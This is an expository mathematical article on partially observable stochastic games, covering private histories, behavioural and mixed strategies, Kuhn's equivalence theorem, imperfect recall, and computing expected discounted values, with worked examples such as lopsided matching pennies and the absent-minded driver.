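# Behavioural strategies and private histories in sequential games with imperfect information, and why the policy space grows with the horizon

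## The game and each player's private history

In a sequential game with imperfect information, players make several decisions over time, and at least one of them has to decide without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the usual example, because players know their own cards and the bets on the table but have to guess at the rest. A guard and an intruder who move through the same building without seeing each other are in a similar position.

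In chess, both players can see on the board nearly everything they need to choose the next move, however the position came about. In poker, each player acts on a private record of what they have done and seen, and the opponent holds a different record. A strategy therefore has to give the probability of each action for every record the player might end up with. Longer games allow more records, so the set of strategies grows with the length of the game. This growth causes much of the difficulty of solving these games.

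Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree, in a form Harold Kuhn set out in 1953. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning more often specify a hidden state and the probabilities that govern it. This description is more compact, and the tree can be derived from it almost mechanically.

### The partially observable stochastic game

A partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, is a game played in stages on a hidden state, in which the players act simultaneously and each then receives a private observation. In the two-player zero-sum case, whatever one player gains the other loses. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, build this game from ten ingredients:

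- S is a finite set of hidden states. A state holds everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, and neither player observes it directly.
- A^1 and A^2 are the finite sets of actions open to player 1 and player 2. Each action is private to the player who takes it.
- Z^1 and Z^2 are the finite sets of observations that each player can receive.
- P(s′, z^1, z^2 | s, a^1, a^2) is the probability that the state moves from s to s′ while player 1 observes z^1 and player 2 observes z^2, if they have just taken actions a^1 and a^2.
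- r(s, a^1, a^2) is the reward to player 1 at that stage. Player 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
- H is the horizon, the number of stages. Stages run from t = 0 to H − 1.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward at stage t counts γ^t times its face value.
- b_0 is the probability distribution from which the initial state comes.

At stage t, the game is in state s_t. Player 1 chooses a^1_t and player 2 chooses a^2_t, neither knowing the other's choice, and the reward r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t) accrues. A random draw from P then determines the new state s_{t+1} and the observations z^1_{t+1} and z^2_{t+1}, and each player receives their own observation. Both players know all ten ingredients of the game, but not how the random draws came out or what the other player did.

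The probability P covers the new state and both observations together, so the players' observations can be correlated. For example, two noisy sensors in the same fog tend to fail at the same time, and a model that gave each player an independent observation could not express this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) keeps the observation probabilities joint for this reason. Many papers split P into a transition probability for s′ and an observation probability given s′ and the actions. The split still allows correlation between the players as long as the observation probability is a joint distribution over z^1 and z^2.

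Players do not observe rewards directly. A reward could reveal something about the hidden state, so by convention everything a player learns comes through the observations. A modeller who wants players to see their winnings includes them in Z^1 and Z^2. Cards on the table and announced bets can be included as a component that both observations share. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) instead gives public observations their own set, which makes it easier to reason about what both players know.

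Papers also differ on the discount factor γ. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) requires γ to be less than 1, while Delage and colleagues allow γ = 1. With a finite horizon, the total reward is finite either way, so the difference does not matter here.

### Matching pennies in two stages

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose a side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Delage and colleagues spread the game over two stages: player 1 picks a side at stage 0, and player 2 picks at stage 1 without having seen player 1's choice. Player 1 receives +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. In a lopsided variant, player 1 receives +2 for two heads, +1 for two tails and −1 if the sides differ. This variant is more instructive because its solution is not to toss a fair coin.

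To write this as a POSG, take three hidden states. The game begins in s_i with probability 1. If player 1 chooses heads at stage 0 the state moves to s_h, and if player 1 chooses tails it moves to s_t, so the hidden state at stage 1 is a memory of player 1's choice. Both players have the actions "heads" and "tails". Both have a single possible observation, "none", which carries no information. The horizon is H = 2 and the discount factor is γ = 1. Every reward at stage 0 is zero. At stage 1 the reward to player 1 depends on the state and on player 2's action:

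| State at stage 1 | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| s_h (player 1 picked heads) | +2 | −1 |
| s_t (player 1 picked tails) | −1 | +1 |

In a POSG both players act at every stage, so player 2 must also act at stage 0 and player 1 must also act at stage 1. Neither of these actions affects the state or the reward. They are included to fit the format, and for most purposes one can ignore them.

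### Private and joint histories

At stage 0 nobody has done or seen anything, so each player's private history is empty. After the first stage, player i has taken an action a^i_0 and received an observation z^i_1, and the history is the pair (a^i_0, z^i_1). Each further stage adds one action and one observation at the end. Before stage t the private history of player i is

θ^i_t = (a^i_0, z^i_1, a^i_1, z^i_2, …, a^i_{t−1}, z^i_t).

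Many authors call this an action-observation history. Some start it with an observation rather than an action, as in the single-player model of *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), where the agent receives an observation before its first action. It is easy to convert between the two conventions. For example, a card game in which players look at their hands before betting fits the definition above if stage 0 is the deal, the actions at stage 0 have no effect, and z^i_1 is player i's hand.

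The joint history θ_t = (θ^1_t, θ^2_t) combines the two private histories. Player 1 sees only θ^1_t and player 2 sees only θ^2_t, but an outside analyst can calculate the probability of each joint history from the rules and the two strategies. Even the joint history may not reveal the hidden state, because both players' observations can be wrong, as when both mistakenly hear a noise on the left.

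In matching pennies, both players' histories are empty at stage 0. At stage 1, player 1 has one of two histories, (heads, none) or (tails, none), and formally so does player 2, which makes four joint histories. But player 2's action at stage 0 had no effect, so player 2 has no reason to decide differently after them, and the two histories can be merged into one, "(any, none)". This leaves two joint histories, which differ only in the side that player 1 chose. The only decisions that affect the outcome are player 1's at the empty history and player 2's at (any, none), and player 2 must decide without knowing which of the two joint histories has occurred.

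A player who follows a deterministic plan does not need to record their own actions, because they can work them out from their observations. The plan fixes the first action, the plan and the first observation fix the second, and so on. Both *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) define deterministic strategies on observations for this reason. This reconstruction fails when a player randomises, because the same observations can then follow different actions.

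The decentralised tiger problem, a standard test problem, shows what would be lost. Two players stand in a hallway with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and both arrangements are equally likely. Each player can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and then hears a noise from the left or the right. When both players listen, each hears the noise on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. When either player opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are again placed at random. Neither player is told of this reset, even if the tiger has just attacked them, which the modellers admit is a little unnatural.

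Suppose a player tosses a coin at each stage to decide between listening and opening a door, and hears "left" at both of the first two stages. If both players listened both times, the two noises concern the same tiger, and the probability that it is behind the left door is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the player opened a door at the second stage, the tiger's position was randomised again before the second noise, so the first noise gives no information about where the tiger is now. The observations are the same in both cases, so the player can distinguish them only by the record of its own actions.

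Remembering their own past actions also helps a player infer the opponent's history, because those actions can influence what the opponent observes. A poker player who remembered the cards and the opponent's replies, but not whether they themselves had raised, would struggle to interpret those replies.

### Information sets and game trees

The extensive form of a game is a tree. Each node before the end points is a point where someone has to move, each edge is a move, and each end point gives the payoffs. Chance counts as an extra player that moves with known probabilities. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must use the same distribution over actions at all of them.

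In the tree form of a POSG, chance first draws the initial state from b_0. In each stage, player 1 moves, then player 2, and then chance draws the next state and the two observations. Moving second gives player 2 no advantage, because player 2's information set contains a node for every action that player 1 may just have taken and so doesn't reveal which one was chosen. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, call this conversion serialisation and show that it leaves the game strategically unchanged.

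In the resulting tree, an information set at which player i moves consists of exactly those nodes at which player i has the same private history. The private history is what the player remembers, and given that history, the player might be at any node in the set. Each private history at which player i moves therefore corresponds to exactly one information set, and each of player i's information sets to exactly one private history.

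In Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets, and any bet is one further chip. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows only their own card and the bet. The opponent may have the jack or the king, so the information set contains two nodes. Garrido-Merchán counts six information sets for each player in the whole game, one for each card in each of the two betting situations where that player has to act.

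The tree for two-stage matching pennies is even smaller if we leave out the moves that have no effect. Player 1 moves at the root, and Player 2 then moves at one of two nodes in a single information set. The four end points have payoffs +2, −1, −1 and +1. If the players chose simultaneously, the tree and the strategic situation would be the same, because each player would have the same information when choosing.

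Every POSG can be written as a game tree. Converting a tree to a POSG requires two conditions, which Kovařík and colleagues prove are sufficient. Knowing when the two are equivalent is useful because each research community has results that the other would like to use.

The first condition is perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets an action they took or an observation they received. In the game tree, all the nodes in one of a player's information sets must follow the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. For example, two nodes cannot share an information set if the player acted differently on the way to them. A POSG always has perfect recall because each private history keeps all the player's earlier actions and observations. Strategies behave differently without perfect recall, as discussed under randomised strategies.

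The second condition is timeability. Every node must be assignable a time, such that time advances by at least one unit with each move and all nodes in an information set have the same time. Some trees violate this condition. In one such tree, a coin toss decides which of two players moves first, and neither player learns whether the other has already moved. Player 1's information set would need a time earlier than player 2's to fit one outcome of the toss and later than player 2's to fit the other. Real players with watches could not be in this situation, because they could tell from the time whether they were moving first or second. Such trees cannot arise in a POSG, because every stage adds an entry to every player's history and each player can count the stages.

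Neither condition is very restrictive. Kovařík and colleagues point out that no real game against people can force a player to forget or stop a player from keeping time, so the equivalence covers practically every game that anyone would want to solve. They state their theorems for a slight extension of the POSG, the factored-observation stochastic game, in which each observation has a public and a private part. Ignoring this split gives an ordinary POSG in which every player has the same information, choices and outcomes. Converting a tree to a POSG may require adding chance moves with only one possible result to fill gaps in the timing, but this at most squares the number of nodes.

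A classical tree specifies what a player knows only at that player's own turns. It does not specify what the other players know in the meantime, or whether a given fact is public. Kovařík and colleagues give two games that have different public information but the same classical tree, so the tree alone does not determine the public information. Methods that rely on common knowledge between the players therefore need a richer description, such as the POSG with public observations.

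### Nash equilibrium, common payoffs and the single player

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Write V(β^1, β^2) for the expected discounted total reward to player 1 when the players use strategies β^1 and β^2. In a zero-sum game player 1 wants V to be large and player 2 wants it to be small, so the profile (β^1\*, β^2\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

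V(β^1, β^2\*) ≤ V(β^1\*, β^2\*) ≤ V(β^1\*, β^2)

for every alternative β^1 and every alternative β^2. A finite-horizon zero-sum POSG always has such an equilibrium. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, derive this from the tree: the game unrolls into a finite zero-sum tree with perfect recall, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to it. By that theorem, the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. This common number is the value of the game, and every equilibrium attains it.

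In two-stage matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because player 2 would rather switch if the sides match and player 1 would if they differ. So the players have to randomise. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability p. If player 2 picks heads, player 1 expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. If player 2 picks tails, player 1 expects −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two, which is the amount player 1 is guaranteed, is largest where they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, where the guarantee is 1/5. The same calculation for player 2 also gives heads with probability 2/5, and holds player 1 to 1/5. Player 1 picks heads less often than tails, even though two heads pay the most, because player 2 would always pick tails if player 1 picked heads more than 2/5 of the time.

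If both players receive the same reward instead of opposite ones, and the tuple is otherwise identical, the planning literature calls the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The players are now a team, so one strategy profile can be best for both. The best profile is a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would help both, and the profile would not have been the best. However, a Nash equilibrium need not be the best profile. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players each choose 0 or 1. They both receive 0 if both choose 0, a large prize K if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone incurs the penalty, but it falls short of the best outcome by K, which can be arbitrarily large.

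Players who share a reward still have private histories, and this can lower their score. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two rescuers who look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and lose points if they split up. A planner who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would score 6 on average. If splitting up loses them 2 points, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, and they average 5.36. If it loses them 20, they do best to ignore the signals and always go to the same door, and they average 0.

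With only one player, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state is still hidden and the observations are still noisy, but there is no second history to account for. The player can replace their own history with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, without losing anything that matters for later decisions. With two players, a belief about the hidden state alone is not enough, because what happens next also depends on the other player's action, which depends on that player's history.

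A lone player with perfect recall also loses nothing by choosing its actions deterministically, as *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) explains, and the same is true of a team with a common reward. In the zero-sum game, deterministic play can lower a player's payoff. If player 1 in matching pennies plays heads for certain, player 2's best reply is tails, and player 1 gets −1 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1/5.

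## Decision rules, behavioural strategies and mixed strategies

A player who wants to be unpredictable can either draw a complete plan at random before the game and follow it to the end, or make a fresh random draw at every decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who forgets nothing can produce exactly the same play either way. Solution methods depend on this result because the second way usually takes far fewer numbers to describe. The conversion between the two is short but easy to get wrong, and it fails for a player who forgets.

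### Decision rules and partial strategy profiles

A decision rule β^i_t assigns a probability distribution over the actions in A^i to each private history θ^i_t that player i might have at stage t. The probability of action a at that history is β^i_t(a | θ^i_t). The rule is deterministic if each distribution assigns probability 1 to a single action.

In the decentralised tiger problem, a player has three actions and hears one of two noises, so there are six possible private histories at stage 1. A decision rule for that stage contains one distribution over actions for each history, although the player will use only one of the six and nobody knows in advance which.

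The two players' rules for the same stage form a decision-rule profile, β_t = (β^1_t, β^2_t). A behavioural strategy for player i is one decision rule per stage,

β^i_{0:H−1} = (β^i_0, β^i_1, …, β^i_{H−1}),

and a strategy profile β_{0:H−1} contains one such strategy for each player. The subscript gives the first and last stages covered. When a strategy covers the whole game we can drop it, as in V(β^1, β^2).

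Many planning methods build a profile stage by stage, so they need notation for an unfinished one. The partial strategy profile β_{0:t−1} contains both players' decision rules for the stages before t and leaves the later stages open. The suffix β_{t:H−1} contains the rules for the remaining stages. Delage and colleagues write ⊕ for joining the pieces:

β_{0:t−1} ⊕ β_t = β_{0:t}, and β_{0:t−1} ⊕ β_{t:H−1} = β_{0:H−1}.

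At t = 0, the partial profile is empty and the suffix is the whole profile. In two-stage matching pennies, the partial profile β_{0:0} contains the rules for stage 0, including player 1's probability of heads, and the suffix β_{1:1} contains the rules for stage 1, including player 2's probability of heads.

A suffix must cover even histories that the partial profile rules out. If player 1 always picks heads at stage 0, the history (tails, none) never occurs, but player 1's rule for stage 1 still gives it a distribution. That distribution does not affect the value of this profile, but it would matter if the same suffix followed a different partial profile.

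### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure strategy π^i fixes one action at every private history of player i. A mixed strategy μ^i is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before stage 0 and then follows it without further randomness. With a behavioural strategy, the player draws an action at each private history as it comes up, independently of earlier draws.

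In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so Garrido-Merchán counts 2^6 = 64 pure strategies per player. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the 64, which takes 63 free numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. A behavioural strategy takes only six numbers, one probability per information set.

Some of those 64 pure strategies differ only in actions that are never played. For example, a first player who bets with the king will never check with the king and then face a bet, but a pure strategy must still fix an action for that case. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, remove this redundancy by leaving a blank at every information set that the strategy itself rules out. They call the result the reduced form, and two pure strategies with the same reduced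 form always lead to the same play.

### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies for the same player are equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution over the possible courses of the game, whatever strategies the other players use. By Kuhn's theorem, if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. Equivalent strategies give the same expected payoff against every opponent, so a player with perfect recall loses nothing by considering only behavioural strategies.

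To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, make all the random draws in advance. Before the game, draw an action for every private history, independently and with the behavioural probabilities, and write down the results. The list is a pure strategy, and the probability of ending up with the list π is

μ(π) = ∏_θ β(π(θ) | θ),

where the product runs over all the player's private histories at all stages. Drawing early changes nothing, because any one play of the game uses the draw for a given history at most once.

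The opposite conversion takes more care. Let us say that a pure strategy *reaches* a private history θ if it takes all the actions recorded in θ. (Whether θ actually occurs also depends on chance and on the opponent, but the player controls neither.) Let W(θ) be the total weight that the mixture puts on pure strategies that reach θ, and let W(θ, a) be the weight on those that reach θ and then take action a. The equivalent behavioural strategy is

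β(a | θ) = W(θ, a) / W(θ).

This is a conditional probability, which *Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (2026) describes as conditioning the distribution over complete histories on those that pass through the information set. If W(θ) = 0, the player never reaches θ, and any distribution can be used there.

The formula works because the weights cancel along each course of play. If the player takes action a at θ and then observes z, the new private history is θ′ = (θ, a, z). The pure strategies that reach θ′ are exactly those that reach θ and take a there, since the player doesn't choose z. Therefore W(θ′) = W(θ, a), so the numerator W(θ, a) at one stage is the denominator W(θ′) at the next. When we multiply the behavioural probabilities along the whole history, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is 1 because every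 pure strategy reaches the empty history. The product is the total weight of the pure strategies that take this whole sequence of actions, which is the probability that the mixed strategy takes it.

The cancellation requires perfect recall. If the player forgot a, pure strategies that choose a different action at θ would also reach θ′, so W(θ′) would be larger than W(θ, a).

A mixed strategy determines its equivalent behavioural strategy except at histories it never reaches, but many mixed strategies can have the same behavioural equivalent. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) includes this point in its statement of the theorem. Suppose a player sees a red or a green light and then goes left or right. One mixture goes left on both colours with probability 1/2 and right on both otherwise. Another goes left on red and right on green with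 probability 1/2, and does the reverse otherwise. Under both mixtures, the player goes left half the time after red and half the time after green. The mixtures differ only in how the choice after red is correlated with the choice after green, and no single play includes both choices.

Kuhn proved his theorem for finite games, and Robert Aumann extended it in 1964 to games with infinitely many stages or a continuum of actions. In such games it can be impossible to put a sensible probability distribution on the set of all pure strategies, so Aumann described a mixed strategy as a rule that returns an action given the player's information and a random number drawn before play. The rule must be measurable, meaning regular enough for probabilities and expected payoffs to exist. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, show why with a bargaining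 game in which one player offers a share between 0 and 1 and the other accepts if the offer lies in some set. If that set is irregular enough, the probability of acceptance is undefined. The finite-horizon POSG has finitely many histories and actions, so Kuhn's original version covers it.

### Averaging two plans

The most common mistake in converting a mixture is to average the probabilities at each stage separately. Suppose a single player acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and the player's observations carry no information. The player scores 1 for A followed by B and 0 otherwise. If the player mixes the plans "A then B" and "B then A" with equal weight, the expected score is 1/2, because only the first plan scores and the player follows it half the time.

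At stage 0 one plan chooses A and the other chooses B, so the average probability of A is 1/2. At stage 1 the average probability of B is also 1/2. If the player uses these averages as a behavioural strategy, the player chooses A and then B with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and earns half as much as with the mixture.

The error is at stage 1. After the player has chosen A, the plan "B then A" can no longer be the one they drew, but the average still gives it half the weight. Kuhn's conversion removes it:

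| Private history | Weight that reaches it | Weight that reaches it and takes B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (A, none) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (B, none) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The correct behavioural strategy is therefore to toss a fair coin at stage 0 and then always switch. It plays A and then B with probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, as the mixture does. The second and third rows of the table have different probabilities, so the player must remember their own first action to follow this strategy.

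If the mixture gives "A then B" weight λ instead of 1/2, it earns λ, while the stage-by-stage average earns λ². At λ = 0.9, these payoffs are 0.9 and 0.81. A mixture's payoff is linear in its weights. A behavioural strategy that plays A at stage 0 with probability x and B after A with probability y earns xy, which is not linear in x and y together. Averaging stage by stage can still give the right answer by luck. If the plan that never scores were "B then B", both plans would have B at stage 1, and with equal weights the average would earn the correct 1/2.

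A pure strategy here specifies a first action, an action after A and an action after B. The original plan "A then B" means A first and then B after either action, and "B then A" means B first and then A after either action. If we convert the table back into a mixed strategy, the product formula instead gives weight 1/2 to each of two pure strategies that choose B after A and A after B, one starting with A and the other with B. Each differs from the original plan with the same first action only at the history which that action rules out, so the reduced forms are the same.

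The same care is necessary when averaging strategies that are themselves random. This comes up in practice because counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker-like games, produces a long series of strategies, and it is their average that approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose we want the average of behavioural strategies β_1, β_2, … with weights w_1, w_2, …. For each strategy k, let ρ_k(θ) be the product of the player's own action probabilities along the history θ, known as its realisation weight. The correct average is

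β̄(a | θ) = Σ_k w_k ρ_k(θ) β_k(a | θ) / Σ_k w_k ρ_k(θ).

A strategy that rarely takes the actions leading to θ therefore has little influence on what the average does there.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine someone in a bar planning the drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one they will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

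Both intersections are in one information set, so there are only two pure strategies. "Always exit" takes the first exit and earns 0, and "always continue" ends at the motel and earns 1. A mixed strategy picks one of these at random in the bar, so it earns at most 1. No mixture gets the driver home, because that requires continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second.

A behavioural strategy makes a new draw at each intersection. If the driver continues with probability p each time, they reach the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

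p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin yields 5/4, which is more than any mixed strategy yields. Here a behavioural strategy has no mixed equivalent, because one play can reach the same information set twice and a pure strategy drawn in advance must prescribe the same action both times.

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in a puzzle about what happens on the road. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. On arriving at an intersection, they should therefore believe that it is the first with probability 3/5. If they could now choose a new p for this intersection and any later one, they would expect

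(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3, not 2/3. The driver has learned nothing that they did not expect to learn, but they want to change the plan.

This conflict depends on the assumption that a change of mind at one intersection also changes what the driver does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein show that it disappears if the driver takes the behaviour at the other intersection as fixed, because exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5 and the driver has no reason to abandon the original plan. They find both ways of reasoning appealing and do not choose between them. Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The comparison of strategies made in the bar is undisputed and is enough to show that Kuhn's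 theorem fails here.

### Forgetting one's own move

Forgetting can also make behavioural strategies weaker than mixed ones. Suppose player 1 picks A or B, forgets the choice, and then picks again. Player 2 sees neither pick and guesses A or B. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the two picks match and player 2 guessed the other letter. Otherwise both players get 0.

With a mixed strategy, player 1 can draw "A both times" or "B both times" with equal probability. The picks always match and player 2 guesses wrong half the time, so player 1 earns 1/2. With a behavioural strategy, the second pick can't depend on the first. If player 1 picks A with probability x the first time and y the second, they earn xy when player 2 guesses B and (1 − x)(1 − y) when player 2 guesses A. The product of these amounts is x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The best guarantee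 is therefore 1/4, at x = y = 1/2. The mixed strategy earns twice as much because its two picks are correlated. A behavioural strategy can't reproduce that correlation if the player has forgotten the first pick, but a player with perfect recall could toss a coin for the first pick and then repeat it.

This small game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Player 1 can earn at least 1/2 against any probabilities player 2 uses, by always picking the letter that player 2 guesses less often. But player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/4 or less against any behavioural strategy. In an equilibrium, player 1's payoff would therefore have to be both at least 1/2 and at most 1/4, which is impossible. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) cites a 2008 example by Philipp Wichardt that makes the same general point, and notes that even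 deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is computationally hard.

A forgetful player may be unable to use the mixed strategy, because someone who can't remember their first pick may not remember which plan they drew either. Zheng and colleagues therefore regard behavioural strategies as the natural choice under imperfect recall. But the player may be a team. Two teammates who each make one of the picks and cannot communicate during the game are together in the same position as the forgetful player, yet they can easily toss a coin together beforehand. Carminati and colleagues treat the two situations as equivalent and give bridge partners and colluding poker players as examples. Mixed strategies then correspond to a team that coordinates before play, and behavioural strategies to one whose members randomise independently.

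A team that coordinates in this way has a harder problem to compute than a single player who remembers everything. Some algorithms solve a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of its tree. Without perfect recall, finding an equilibrium in mixed strategies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

Programs for large games sometimes merge histories to save memory, which can discard the player's own earlier actions. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers strategies run by a machine with finite memory, which can randomise its starting memory, its memory updates or its choice of actions. The behaviour it can produce depends on which of these are random, so Kuhn's equivalence doesn't carry over to finite memory.

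As Garrido-Merchán notes, every behavioural strategy still has an equivalent mixed strategy as long as no play visits the same information set twice. The driver violates this condition, and some behavioural strategies in that game have no mixed equivalent. The player in the guessing game satisfies it, so only the conversion from mixed to behavioural strategies fails there.

### Why opponents randomise and teams need not

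Suppose two players share a payoff and currently use some behavioural strategy profile. Choose one private history of one player and hold everything else fixed. Each play passes through that history at most once, so the expected payoff has the form

c + Σ_a β(a | θ) g(a),

where neither c nor the numbers g(a) depend on the distribution at θ. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Moving all the weight to an action with the largest g(a) therefore can't lower the payoff. Now do the same at the next history, with g(a) recalculated for the changed profile, and continue through all the private histories of both players. At the end every decision rule is deterministic, and the team earns at least as much as before. There are finitely many deterministic profiles, so the best of them is an optimal profile for the team.

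Piccione and Rubinstein give this argument for a single decision maker and credit it to John Isbell, who published it in 1957. Isbell also suggested treating the decision maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times. Under that interpretation, the argument also applies to teams. It does not apply to the absent-minded driver, whose payoff contains p² because one play can pass through the information set twice.

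For example, suppose two teammates each choose A or B without communicating, and the team scores 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If both toss fair coins, they score 1/2 on average. If the first teammate switches to always choosing A, the average is still 1/2. The second teammate then does best to choose A as well, which raises the score to 1, so neither teammate benefits from randomising.

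In a zero-sum game, the same reasoning shows that a player always has a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent. In the lopsided matching pennies game, player 1 gets the same expected payoff from heads as from tails against player 2's equilibrium strategy. Player 1 would therefore lose nothing by always picking heads if player 2's strategy stayed fixed, but player 2 would respond by switching to tails.

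Player 1 therefore has to judge a strategy by the lowest payoff that player 2's reply can leave. Against each fixed reply, player 1's payoff is a straight line in the probability of heads, so it is highest at a probability of 0 or 1. The smaller of two such payoffs can be highest where the lines cross, which is why the equilibrium probability is 2/5. Player 2 can't exploit knowing this probability as long as the result of the draw stays secret.

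Hidden information and simultaneous moves make this secrecy useful. In chess, where the players take turns and see every move, each side has an optimal strategy without randomness. A team also needs randomness once it has an opponent. In the guessing game, for example, teammates who always picked the same letter would lose to a player who guessed it.

Buffet and colleagues point out that a planner for a team can search only the finitely many deterministic profiles, while a planner for a zero-sum game has to search a continuous space. At stage 0 of matching pennies, for example, player 1 has two deterministic decision rules, but a behavioural decision rule can assign heads any probability between 0 and 1.

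## The expected discounted value of a strategy profile

Once both players have chosen their strategies, the rules of the game determine how likely each course of play is, and player 1's expected reward is a single number. Write R_t = r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t) for the reward at stage t. The value of the strategy profile β is

V_0(β) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t R_t | β ].

This is V(β^1, β^2) from the definition of Nash equilibrium. The subscript 0 marks the stage at which counting starts. The expectation is over the initial state, the random draws from P and the players' random choices.

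The discount factor γ can represent impatience or the probability that play continues after each stage. Under the second interpretation, players receive the stage-t reward with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total.

### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory ω is one complete course of the game, including the hidden states:

ω = (s_0, a_0, s_1, z_1, a_1, …, s_{H−1}, z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}),

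where a_t and z_t contain both players' actions and observations. To find its probability, multiply the probabilities of its steps in order and then sort the factors by who controls them:

Pr(ω | β) = C(ω) · ρ^1(ω) · ρ^2(ω).

The chance factor contains everything that the rules determine:

C(ω) = b_0(s_0) · ∏_{t=0}^{H−2} P(s_{t+1}, z_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Player i's factor is the product of the probabilities with which that player's strategy picks the actions in ω:

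ρ^i(ω) = ∏_{t=0}^{H−1} β^i_t(a^i_t | θ^i_t).

Each player's strategy enters the formula only through that player's own factor, ρ^1 or ρ^2. The chance factor is the same for every profile, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. The formula relies on the players drawing their actions independently. Garrido-Merchán notes that this independence is the only reason expected payoffs are products of the players' probabilities. If the players based their actions on a shared coin flip during the game, the probability of their joint choices would no longer split into one factor per player.

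### Summing over trajectories

The most direct way to compute the value is to multiply the probability of each trajectory by its discounted reward and add up the results:

V_0(β) = Σ_ω C(ω) ρ^1(ω) ρ^2(ω) Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t r(s_t, a_t).

Take the lopsided two-stage matching pennies game, now with γ = 0.9. Player 1 picks heads with probability p at stage 0, and player 2 picks heads with probability q at stage 1. Leaving out the moves without effect, there are four trajectories. Chance decides nothing in this game, so the chance factor is 1 in each of them. The reward comes at stage 1 and therefore counts 0.9 times its face value. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5:

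| Player 1, player 2 | Probability | Discounted reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.630 |
| heads, tails | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | −0.9 | −0.315 |
| tails, heads | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | −0.9 | −0.135 |
| tails, tails | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

The contributions add up to 0.315. For general p and q, the same sum is

V_0 = γ[2pq − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = γ(5pq − 2p − 2q + 1).

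At the equilibrium, where p = q = 0.4, this gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

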